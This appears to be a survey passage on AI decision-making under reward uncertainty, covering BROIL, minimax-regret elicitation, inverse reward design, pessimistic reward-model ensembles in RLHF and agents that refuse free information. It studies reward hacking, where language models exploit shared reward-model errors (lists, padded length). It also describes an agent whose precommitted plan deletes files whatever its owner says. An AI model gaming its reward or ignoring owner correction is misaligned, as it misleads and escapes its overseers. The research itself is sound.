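Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine expected reward with CVaR. Their method, BROIL, picks the policy that maximizes

λ · (average over all hypotheses) + (1 − λ) · (average over the worst tail)

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is ordinary expected reward, and at λ = 0 only the tail matters.

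They prefer CVaR to the better-known value at risk, which reports only the threshold where the tail begins. With a 10% tail and a probability of 0.95 on A, deleting the folder has a value at risk of 10, because it earns 10 in at least 90% of cases. The possible loss of 20 disappears from view. CVaR includes it, and can be computed for a finite list of hypotheses as

max over σ of [σ − E[max(σ − X, 0)] / t]

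where X is the policy's total reward, t is the share of cases in the tail, and E averages over the hypotheses. For deleting, the best σ is 10. The payoff falls 30 short of that with probability 0.05, for an average shortfall of 1.5. Dividing by 0.1 gives 15, and 10 − 15 = −5, as in the table.

At these odds, BROIL scores deleting at 8.5λ − 5(1 − λ) and archiving at 5.95λ + 5.5(1 − λ). The agent deletes only if λ is above about 0.80. The size of the tail matters as well. With a 5% tail, which contains nothing but hypothesis B, λ has to be above 0.91. If the agent looks only at the tail, it still deletes once the tail covers more than about 36% of cases. (A related family, k-of-N policies, plans for the worst *k* of *N* sampled reward functions.)

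When the world has a manageable number of states and the agent knows how its actions change them, BROIL becomes a linear program, an optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. Brown and colleagues first tried it on a machine that wears out in four stages. Replacing parts is expensive, while doing nothing is usually cheap but carries a growing risk of very costly damage. They drew 2,000 possible reward functions and treated the worst 1% as the tail. With λ = 1, the agent never replaced any parts. With λ = 0, it always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes in the two stages before. With intermediate values, it gave up a little expected reward and did much better in the tail.

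The second test was a grid of red and white cells with unknown costs. The agent saw one demonstration, in which someone reached the exit using only white cells. It then had to choose a route from a corner where a shortcut crossed red cells. With λ = 0, it took a short route through a red cell, because the demonstration had not ruled out that white cells were costly too, and a long detour across them could have been worse.

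Brown and colleagues also tried judging each policy by how much better or worse it did than the demonstrator under the same hypothesis. With λ = 0, the agent then avoided red completely. If white cells are penalized, the demonstrator is penalized for crossing them too, so a long white path no longer looks so bad by comparison. But if red cells are penalized, an agent that crosses them incurs a penalty that the demonstrator avoided.

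BROIL had a better average and a better tail than two older methods on this grid, but the scores came from the agent's own posterior. They show that BROIL makes good use of the agent's beliefs, but not whether it would protect an agent whose beliefs are wrong.

### BROIL on larger problems

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, adapted the method to problems where the agent moves continuously and has to learn the effects of its actions by trial and error. Their version, PG-BROIL, repeats these steps:

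1. Run the current policy several times and score the runs under every reward hypothesis.
2. Find the hypotheses under which the policy does worst, up to the size of the tail.
3. Adjust the policy to do better on all the hypotheses, with extra weight on those in the tail.

With λ = 0.5 and a 10% tail, a hypothesis in the tail gets eleven times as much weight, relative to its probability, as one outside it. Which hypotheses fall in the tail can change as the policy improves. Language-model training uses similar pessimism with groups of reward models.

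In one test, a simulated robot could reach its goal faster by crossing a grey area. Crossing was worth 5 on average, but it had a 5% chance of being worth −500. The robot drove straight through when λ was large and took a longer route around when λ was small. Putting all the weight on the tail (λ = 0) made training unstable, and the resulting policy had both a lower average and a worse tail than the one for λ = 0.2.

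Javed and colleagues then had agents infer the reward from people's preferences between pairs of demonstrations. In TrashBot, three comparisons were meant to teach a robot to collect trash and stay out of a grey border. In Reacher, five comparisons taught a robot arm to reach a target but gave no information about a region that sometimes lay in the way. The table compares three ways of using what the agents inferred.

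| Agent plans for | TrashBot: trash collected | TrashBot: steps in grey border | Reacher: steps in unknown region | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Average reward function | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Average and worst tail (PG-BROIL) | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

In TrashBot, hedging made the robot more active. The robot spent more time in the white central area in the preferred demonstrations, so the average reward function gave about as much reward for being there as for collecting trash. A robot could score well on that function without collecting much. But many individual hypotheses penalized time in the white area, and under those the robot had to collect trash to offset the penalty.

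In the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while none of the five alternatives scored above 1.7. Both the average and the most likely reward function strongly favoured landing punches and did not account for the risk of getting hit.

These are large differences, but Javed and colleagues report TrashBot and Boxing results for the value of λ that worked best, 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. Someone deploying the method would have to choose λ without seeing the true reward. The Reacher and Boxing experiments also used only three training runs per method, and the number of steps at the Reacher target varied widely.

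### Asking about the rewards behind the regret

A cautious plan can also show which question to ask next. Regan and Boutilier's agent knows only an upper and a lower bound for the reward of each action in each state. It proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the policy with the smallest largest regret. Also find the reward function that would make this policy look worst, and the best policy for that reward function.
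2. Stop if the largest regret is small enough.
3. Otherwise, multiply the gap between the bounds on each reward by how often either policy would collect it, and choose the reward with the highest result.
4. Ask whether that reward is at least halfway between its bounds. The answer halves the gap. Then return to step 1.

The stopping rule guarantees that if the largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat the current one by more than δ, whichever reward function within the bounds is the true one.

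In the folder example, archiving has a maximum regret of 4, which occurs when A is true and deleting would have been best. The reward for archiving is uncertain by only 1 point, while the reward for deleting is uncertain by 30, so the agent asks whether deleting is worth at least −5. A "yes" rules out B, and a "no" rules out A. If the owner can tolerate a loss of 4, the agent archives the files without asking.

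Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. On average, the agent needed fewer than 50 questions to find a nearly optimal policy and fewer than 100 to reduce its largest possible regret to zero. By then it had still learned little about the reward function, as the combined width of the gaps was 67.8% of what it had been at the start. An agent that always asked about the widest gap reduced this to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly.

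In a second test, the minimax-regret agent divided computing resources between two servers, with 900 unknown rewards. Its regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and it asked about only 12% of the rewards. A maximin agent that chose its questions in a similar way asked about 68%. After the first few questions, the minimax-regret agent even had better worst-case payoffs than the maximin agent, because it had ruled out more of the bad possibilities that mattered.

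The simulated users in these tests always answered correctly, but a real owner may struggle to say whether deleting a folder is worth at least −5. Regan and Boutilier suggest rephrasing such questions as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) also notes that, with this approach, the number of questions the agent will need can't be known in advance, and a small regret for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another. For example, an agent that has learned just enough to tidy this folder may have to ask more questions for the next one.

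Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that finding even one fixed policy that minimizes the largest regret is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They study situations where the answer arrives just before the agent acts, but people have to check or practise its plans in advance. A rescue team, for example, may learn which roads are blocked only when it reaches a disaster area. In their tests, the biggest improvement came from preparing a second policy, which often reduced regret almost to zero. In the folder example, archiving is the best single plan, with a largest regret of 4. If the owner will answer just before the agent starts, preparing both "delete" and "leave" reduces the largest regret to zero.

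### Active versions of inverse reward design

Inverse reward design learns only from the designer's final reward function, which gives little information about how she would rank the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is programming an assistant to book flights. She penalizes price and stopovers, and the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. She forgets to penalize overnight flights because the assistant never chose one by mistake.

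The method asks Alice to choose a reward function from a small set, selected for how much her answer should reveal about the true one. In one question, both reward functions ignore stopovers, but the first would book a $6 overnight flight and the second an $8 daytime flight. Alice would prefer the $7 flight to either, but by choosing the second reward function she reveals that she dislikes flying overnight.

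In simulations, after as few as five questions, asking about small, randomly chosen sets led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. Choosing the sets for their expected information worked even better. But Alice's answers can't reveal how she feels about something that never appears in the training environment, so this method doesn't solve the lava problem.

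In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes new environments to the designer. She looks at how it would behave there under her current reward and revises the reward if necessary. The robot picks the environments where it expects to learn the most about the true reward, and the current reward often fails in them. In a simulated driving task, one of these environments was a fairly empty road with two other cars, which looked easy, but the robot's car crashed.

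They tried this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. Reward functions the experts wrote in response to the robot's proposals led to fewer driving violations than those written for random or visibly difficult environments. However, the robot can propose only environments that its simulator can produce, so the designer still won't see lava if nobody put it in the simulator.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) has the agent collect environments while it is in use and ask a person about them in batches. Until the answers identify the reward function, the agent plans cautiously, either for the worst case or by subtracting the variance of the reward from its average. In simulations, asking the same question about several environments at once was much more efficient than asking repeatedly about one. In the fastest trial, a single question about ten environments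 was enough to find the true reward function, although the person had to answer it separately for each environment.

The agent also learned about new features as they appeared in later batches. While it was very unsure about them, cautious planning roughly halved the variance of its rewards but lost a lot of reward by keeping to safe routes. That loss shrank abruptly once the answers had nearly settled the reward function, at about the same time as an agent planning for the average reward began to choose optimally. Liampas warns that a strong enough penalty on variance could make an agent prefer an action it knows is harmful to a good one whose value is uncertain.

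## Pessimistic reward models in language-model training

Developers who train language models on human preferences routinely work with uncertain rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs for the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an output. Because people could not rate every output, the developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

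### How a language model exploits its reward model

A reward model is most reliable on outputs like the ones people compared, so developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the language model's starting point. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the score for output y to prompt x, π₀ is the language model before this stage of training, and β is the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ more. The best policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

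Errors in the scores go through the same exponential. If the reward model overrates an output by one point, that output's probability relative to a correctly scored one is too high by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact formula for the true reward lost this way, in which β divides each error inside an exponential. A weak penalty lets the language model learn more from the scores but also exploit more of their errors. Typically, the reward model's score keeps rising during training, while the quality that people would report rises at first and then falls. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking.

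One response is to optimize less. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. HedgeTune, a method from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), tunes how strongly this selection relies on the scores, and it did better than ordinary best-of-n. Another response is to lower the scores wherever they are uncertain.

### Three ways to combine reward models

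Developers can train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and treat each one as a reward hypothesis. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), these ensembles are the predominant way to measure a reward model's uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried three rules for turning an ensemble's scores into one reward:

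- the mean score
- the lowest score, which is maximin applied to each output separately
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement

Comparisons show only how much better one output is than another for the same prompt, so each reward model can have a different zero point. As with the project folder, this can change which output has the highest minimum score across the models, but not which has the highest mean. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) address this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

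### The effective reward of an uncertain output

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are limits or approximations of a single formula. Let p be the agent's belief about an output's score, such as an equal chance of each ensemble member being right. An imaginary adversary can replace p with a more pessimistic belief Q, but has to pay β · KL(Q ‖ p) for the change. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

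r̃ = min over Q of (E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p))

To find it, define a belief that shifts probability towards low scores:

Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C, with C = E_p[exp(−r/β)]

Dividing by C makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting p = C · Q* · exp(r/β) into the divergence gives, for any Q,

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β · log C

Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. The adversary therefore chooses Q*, and

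r̃ = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

When β is very large, the penalty for changing the belief keeps Q* close to p, and the effective reward approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary moves nearly all the probability to the lowest score, and the effective reward approaches the minimum. Between these limits, expanding the formula in powers of 1/β gives the mean minus variance/(2β), plus terms in higher powers of 1/β. These higher-power terms vanish if the belief is a normal distribution, or bell curve, which leaves the third rule with λ equal to 1/(2β).

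Suppose eight of ten reward models score an output 1 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| β | Adversary's probability on the low score | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | −0.60 | −0.68 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | −0.84 | −2.6 |

At a β of 0.1, the variance formula can give a reward far below any model's score. An output that all ten models score at −1 has no variance, so its reward is −1. Training with this formula would favour that output over one that eight models score at 1 and none scores below −1. The exact formula can't cause this error, because its reward always stays within the range of the models' scores.

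Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles. When β is small, the exact formula depends heavily on the lowest scores, which are hard to estimate from a few models. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models. The approximation is safest when the spread of scores is small relative to β.

In the folder example, with a probability of 0.95 on A, an agent using the exact formula archives the files when β is below about 15 and deletes them when β is higher.

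The derivation needs β only as the penalty on pessimism, but Hahami and colleagues also use it as the drift penalty. They do this for simplicity and note that the two penalties could differ. Using one value for both makes training more pessimistic when the language model is freer to drift, which is when a wrong score can do the most damage.

Pessimism is also a choice, because the formula has an optimistic version. Hahami and colleagues derive this version, β · log E_p[exp(r/β)], by treating training as Bayesian inference. It raises the reward of uncertain outputs. With a β of 1, it gives the example output a reward of 0.81.

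### What the first experiments found

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules on small language models, using ensembles of five reward models and a much larger reward model in place of human judges. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the preference labels, because people often disagree about which output is better. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 outputs per prompt, ensembles beat the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimization, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

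Under reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only when combined with a small drift penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a drift penalty of 0.2 to eliminate it, which made the final results much worse. Hahami and colleagues' formula gives a λ of 50 for a drift penalty of 0.01, while the best value Coste and colleagues found for best-of-n was 0.5. This gap is a reason to set λ and the drift penalty separately.

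Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five copies of a model from scratch and fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on test data that resembled their training data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

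Those differences made ensembles useful. On a summarization task, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the starting model 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately raised it to 90%. Taking the mean of the members' scores was usually the best or close to the best way to combine them, and taking the minimum did worse than the other rules overall.

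But some reward hacks persisted with every ensemble. After an assistant was trained to be helpful, roughly 50% of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became short and omitted numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All the reward models gave these outputs high scores, even though the outputs looked nothing like the ones people had compared.

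### Errors that every model shares

Pessimism lowers a score only when the reward models disagree, so if all ten give a bad output a score of 1, the effective reward is 1 whatever β is.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that training on the mean of n independently trained reward models approaches the result of training on the average of all possible reward models from the same process, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Enlarging the ensemble therefore solves the problem if that average is the true reward, but if the average overrates long answers, it only makes the language model write long answers more reliably.

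It is impossible to tell from the scores alone which case applies. If every model gives long answers two points more than they deserve, the scores are the same as if long answers really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the same holds for any shared error that varies between outputs. Detecting such an error requires outside evidence about quality or a further assumption about the models.

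Outside evidence suggests that shared errors are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of J judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39 in the main test, so the nine were worth 2.2. Adding any number of similar judges could not raise this above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. These judges were classifying sentences, many of them deliberately ambiguous, so the figures for reward models could be different.

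In a test closer to language-model training, Afrin and Shihab had five judges pick the best of 32 answers to school maths problems. Together, the five chose slightly better answers than a single judge did on average, but no rule for combining their scores clearly beat the plain mean. Using the mean led to a correct answer on 12 of the 120 test problems, and using the minimum led to one on 13. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, so few of them were correct.

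Even a varied panel of evaluator models can still become an unreliable source of reward as training continues. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model learning maths from the average verdict of four models from different developers. Its accuracy improved at first, then declined while the panel's verdicts continued to become more favourable.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

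A developer can also use uncertainty to decide when to get better evidence from a more capable judge. This is a way to resolve the uncertainty instead of hedging against it, and the judge has the same role as the folder's owner.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a small model to compare two outputs and estimate how unfamiliar the comparison was. They sent the least familiar comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that is slower but more accurate. Their method measures uncertainty by a comparison's distance from the training data rather than by disagreement within an ensemble. They avoid ensembles of ordinary reward models partly because of the zero-point problem, in which two models can give an output different scores and still rank every pair of outputs the same way. Measuring distance could also flag outputs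 that all members of an ensemble would misjudge in the same way, and Eisenstein and colleagues had recommended research in that direction.

The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a test in which style often favours the worse answer.

| Share of comparisons sent to the judge | Accuracy when sending the most uncertain | Accuracy when sending random ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
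| 27% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The benefit in training was smaller. A language model trained without the judge won 28.1% of its comparisons on a test of open-ended questions. Sending 18% of the training comparisons to the judge raised its win rate to 29.8%, while sending a similar number chosen at random raised it to 28.5%.

Xu and colleagues separate uncertainty caused by a lack of data from uncertainty caused by disagreement among people. They use only the first to decide what to send to a stronger judge, because the judge can make up for missing data but can't settle a question on which people differ. Their threshold doesn't measure the value of information. On safety questions, the judge was right 92.0% of the time and the small model 91.2%, so calling the judge on them gained very little.

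Sending cases to a judge only when a panel disagrees would miss errors the whole panel shares. Kohli's panel of nine judges was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on about 29 of those. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compares several measures of uncertainty on three sets of preferences. Existing methods, including ensembles, generally helped identify reliable scores, but their performance varied from one set to another.

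Uncertainty can also guide which comparisons people make. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, attach an ensemble of small networks to one reward model and use the ensemble's uncertainty to select pairs of outputs for feedback. In their experiments, a larger reward model simulated the human choices. With fewer than 20,000 of these simulated labels, their language model matched one trained in the standard way on 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating the language model and reward model as labels arrived, which helped even without the ensemble.

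### Spreading outputs across the hypotheses

A language model that can offer several outputs can also hedge by varying them. The method of GX-Chen and colleagues, described in the first section, scores a set of outputs under each reward hypothesis by the best output in the set. When the hypotheses are equally likely, this favours an even spread over the answers that are right under each one.

With unequal probabilities, the best spread depends on the size of the set. Let α_i be the probability of hypothesis i, n the number of outputs in a set, and a_i = α_i^(−1/(n−1)). The language model should give the right answer under hypothesis i a probability of

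1 − (k − 1) · a_i / Σ a_j

where the sum covers the k most probable hypotheses, and k is as large as possible without making any of these probabilities zero or negative. For hypotheses with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, sets of two give the three answers probabilities of 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Sets of four give 0.51, 0.38 and 0.11. A larger set has room for an answer that is probably wrong.

Spreading works even when averaging removes the reward. In one experiment, a small network had to continue a list of numbers. One reward function favoured numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last one, and the other favoured the opposite. The two cancelled out, so ordinary training on the average taught the network nothing. GX-Chen and colleagues' method taught it to give each kind of answer about half the time.

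They also trained a model on maths problems with eight judges, each of which rewarded a single answer. Depending on the setting, six, three or one of the judges rewarded the right answer, and the model didn't know which. The method held up better than training on the mean, the minimum or the mean minus the standard deviation of the judges' rewards. On a harder set of problems, success meant getting at least one of several attempts right, which suits a method that spreads its answers.

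This test put pessimistic rewards at a particular disadvantage. Whenever a judge is wrong, no answer satisfies all eight, so every answer's minimum score is 0 and the model has nothing to learn from. If three of the eight judges are right, the correct answer has a mean score of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives about −0.11, which is lower than the 0 given to an answer that no judge supports.

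## Decision rules that turn down free information

Good's theorem, that free information never lowers expected reward, applies only to agents that maximize expected reward. An agent that plans for the worst case can expect to do worse after receiving free information, and may even give up some reward to avoid it.

### A reviewer of unknown reliability

Suppose the agent must decide whether to compress a second folder. The reward for compressing it is 1.2 if the owner wants that and −1 if she doesn't, and the reward for leaving it alone is 0. The agent knows that each possibility has a probability of 1/2, perhaps because half of all owners want such folders compressed. The expected reward for compressing is therefore 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1.

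A reviewer now offers a free report on what the owner wants, but the agent has no idea how reliable the reviewer is. The report is right with probability r, whichever possibility is true. Since the agent starts at even odds, Bayes' rule gives the reported possibility a probability of r. But r could be anything from 0 to 1, so the probability that the owner wants compression goes from exactly 1/2 to anything from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this widening of the range "dilation".

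A maximin agent ignores probabilities, so it would leave this folder alone from the start. A variant called gamma-maximin uses whatever probabilities the agent knows. The agent calculates each action's expected payoff under every probability it can't rule out, then picks the action whose lowest expected payoff is highest. Before the report, it has only one probability to consider, so it compresses the folder, with an expected payoff of 0.1. After either report, the lowest expected payoff for compressing is −1, so it leaves the folder alone and gets 0. The agent can work out in advance that, by this rule, it does better without the report, and it would give up as much as 0.1 in payoff to avoid hearing it.

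An agent with a single probability distribution over r doesn't have this problem. If it considers every value of r equally likely, the average is 1/2 and neither report changes its mind, so the report is worthless to it but harmless.

A modest guarantee of the reviewer's accuracy also solves the problem. If the gamma-maximin agent knows that r is at least 0.8, it compresses the folder only when the report favours compression, and its lowest expected payoff is 0.5 × (0.8 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 1) = 0.38. The report is worth hearing if the guaranteed minimum for r is at least about 0.55. If the agent knows only that the reviewer is no worse than a coin toss, listening halves its lowest expected payoff, from 0.1 to 0.05.

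The same thing can happen with the project folder. A gamma-maximin agent that assigns A a probability of 0.95 deletes the files, for an expected payoff of 8.5. After a report of unknown reliability, it archives them instead, which has an expected payoff of only 5.95 under its original probabilities. It would therefore give up as much as 2.55 to avoid the report. If it assigns A a probability of 0.6, it archives the files whether or not it hears the report, so the report does no harm.

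### Why a committee of Bayesians might refuse to listen

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give an example with the same structure. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin picks an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white is worth 1. Once the agent learns which urn the coin picked, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and a gamma-maximin agent turns the bet down. The agent would therefore pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning which urn was picked.

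Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld had already shown in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) that an agent may in effect accept a loss to avoid free evidence if it represents its beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of one. They also discuss people who value not knowing something for its own sake. Bradley and Steele treat such cases separately because the information isn't really free. Someone about to read a murder mystery, for example, will enjoy it less after hearing who did it.

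Bradley and Steele explain the refusal by comparing the agent to a committee whose members have the same goals but different probability distributions. In the compression decision, one member might be sure that the reviewer is always right, and another that the reviewer is always wrong. The first would compress the folder only after a favourable report, and the second only after an unfavourable one. Each would expect 0.6 from hearing the report if she could then decide alone, because Good's theorem applies to each member separately.

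But they decide together, and under gamma-maximin a single pessimist can block compression. After a favourable report the second member blocks it, and after an unfavourable one the first does. Both can see that listening will lead to a payoff of 0, so they agree not to listen. Bradley and Steele liken this to Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows what he will do once he hears the sirens. He would prefer to stay on board untied, but he can't choose that now.

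### Committing to a plan in advance

One reply is that the agent should choose a complete plan before the report arrives and then stick to it. There are four simple plans for the second folder.

| Plan | Expected payoff if the reviewer is always right | Expected payoff if the reviewer is always wrong | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always compress | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Never compress | 0 | 0 | 0 |
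| Compress only after a favourable report | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Compress only after an unfavourable report | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

The plan with the highest minimum is to compress the folder whatever the reviewer says. An agent that commits to this plan loses nothing by listening to the report.

Grünwald and Halpern prove a general version of this in *When Ignorance is Bliss*. In their example, a doctor knows how common flu and tuberculosis are among her patients, then learns one patient's address. She knows the address may be related to the disease but has no idea how. They prove that if every relation is possible, the treatment that was best before she learned the address has the best worst-case expected result of any plan, including plans that use the address. That treatment's expected result is the same whatever the relation is, and if there is no relation, no plan that uses the address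 can do better.

Ignoring the observation can be much better than updating on it and then planning for the worst. Suppose the agent has to predict whether an event will happen, knows that it happens a third of the time, and loses 1 for each wrong prediction. The agent also sees an observation, but doesn't know how relevant it is to the event. If it ignores the observation, it predicts "no" and loses 1/3 on average. If it updates, it no longer has any idea how likely the event is, so the cautious choice is to toss a coin, which loses 1/2 on average.

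The result requires that the agent knows nothing about the relation and that the loss doesn't depend on the observation itself. If the agent knows the exact relation, it should use the observation as usual. If it has partial knowledge, ignoring the observation may or may not be best.

Committing in advance has drawbacks. The agent has to carry out an action that its own decision rule would reject at that moment, so its designers have to stop it from reconsidering. Grünwald and Halpern call this conflict time inconsistency. The agent also has to foresee every possible reply, and it may have many plans to compare. With three actions and ten possible replies, there are already 59,049 plans.

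The plan can also make the agent impossible to correct. If the agent gives A a probability of 0.95 and knows nothing about how reliable the owner is, the best plan for the project folder is to delete the files whatever she says. An agent committed to this plan would delete them even if she said people needed them. The remedy is to give the agent some information about her reliability. If it knows that her answers are right more than about 75% of the time, the best plan is to delete the files if she says "clutter" and archive them if she says "needed".

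An agent can learn from earlier cases how reliable an observation is, but a short record can mislead it. In one of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, an agent starts with a standard "uninformative" prior and updates it on four past cases. If the observation is irrelevant, the agent's expected loss is about 14% higher than if it had ignored it, a difference of roughly 0.07. But if the observation predicts the outcome perfectly, an agent that ignores it loses 0.5 more than one that learns. Learning looks better by minimax regret in this example, though Grünwald and Halpern had not established whether this holds generally.

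### Allowing ignorance without requiring it

Bradley and Steele prefer to change the decision rule. Under the rule they defend, the agent rejects an action only if some other action has a higher expected payoff under every probability distribution the agent takes seriously. The agent may choose any of the remaining actions.

After a report of unknown reliability, the agent may either compress the second folder or leave it alone, and it doesn't know beforehand which it will do. If the reviewer is always right, listening could be worth 0.6, 0.1, 0 or −0.5, depending on the agent's later choices, while not listening is worth 0.1. Neither option is clearly better, so the agent may listen, but it may also give up a small amount of value to avoid listening.

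They prove that this rule always permits an agent to accept free evidence. By Good's theorem, if the agent takes the best action after each piece of evidence according to any one of its probability distributions, then by that distribution this is at least as good as choosing without the evidence. The rule allows all of those choices, so there is always some way the agent might later choose under which declining the evidence is no better than accepting it.

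This is a weaker guarantee than Good's theorem gives, but Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for sets of probabilities can do better. Gamma-maximin violates independence, the principle that if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% is the same in both gambles. A strong violation, in which the preference reverses, can make an agent pay to avoid information. Bradley and Steele's own rule keeps independence but doesn't require the agent to be able to rank every pair of options.

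That is a drawback for designers, because a working agent has to do something. If they use gamma-maximin to choose among the permitted actions, the original problem comes back, because the agent can again foresee that it will leave the folder alone after any report.

### Evidence that a cautious agent won't pay for

A less extreme failure is to treat useful evidence as worthless. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, lists minimax rules among "ill-founded frequentistic devices". One of his objections, from the 1954 first edition, is that an agent planning for the largest loss might ignore even extensive information. He called such behaviour "ultrapessimistic" and suggested minimax regret instead.

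Suppose the agent also considers the earlier hypothesis under which every action is worth −50. A maximin agent won't give up any reward for a perfect answer about A and B, because its worst payoff is −50 with or without the answer. A minimax-regret agent will still give up as much as 4.

Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, shows that the objection also applies to minimax regret. He proves that for choices between two final actions with at least three possible states of the world, some experiment makes the minimax rule ultrapessimistic, whether the agent applies it to payoffs or regrets.

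This can happen in the project folder example if we add a third hypothesis, C, under which the owner mildly prefers the files to stay where they are. Under C, deleting the files is worth 0, leaving them 3 and archiving them 2. A test can show for certain whether C is true, but it can't distinguish A from B. An agent that minimizes its largest regret would archive the files, with a largest regret of 4 if A is true. If the test rules out C, the agent still doesn't know whether A or B is true, and its largest regret is still 4. It would therefore never give up any reward to run the test. An agent that maximizes expected reward, with probabilities of 0.9 on A, 0.02 on B and 0.08 on C, would give up as much as 0.24, because the test would let it leave the files alone instead of deleting them when C is true.

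Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, replies that minimax regret is still better than the rule Savage originally criticized, which looks only at the worst payoff. In some problems, no experiment has any value to an agent using that rule, but it is always possible to devise a hypothetical experiment that a minimax-regret agent would pay for. Sadler also points out that Bayesian agents decline to pay for some relevant experiments. The 75% reliable answer about the project folder was an example.

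Sadler's reply is convincing about evidence with zero value, but it doesn't justify an agent that would accept a loss to avoid evidence. This can happen if designers define regret in the wrong way. Bonanno (2022), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, extends the rule to people who may see only the result of their action and never learn the true state. Such a person prefers less information to more. To avoid this, designers should measure an agent's regret against the true reward function, even if the agent will never learn what it is.

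### Learning which theory is right

So far, the evidence has been about facts, but an agent might also be unsure which standard to judge its choices by. In *The Value of Normative Information*, Russell (2021) asks whether learning which standard to use is always worthwhile.

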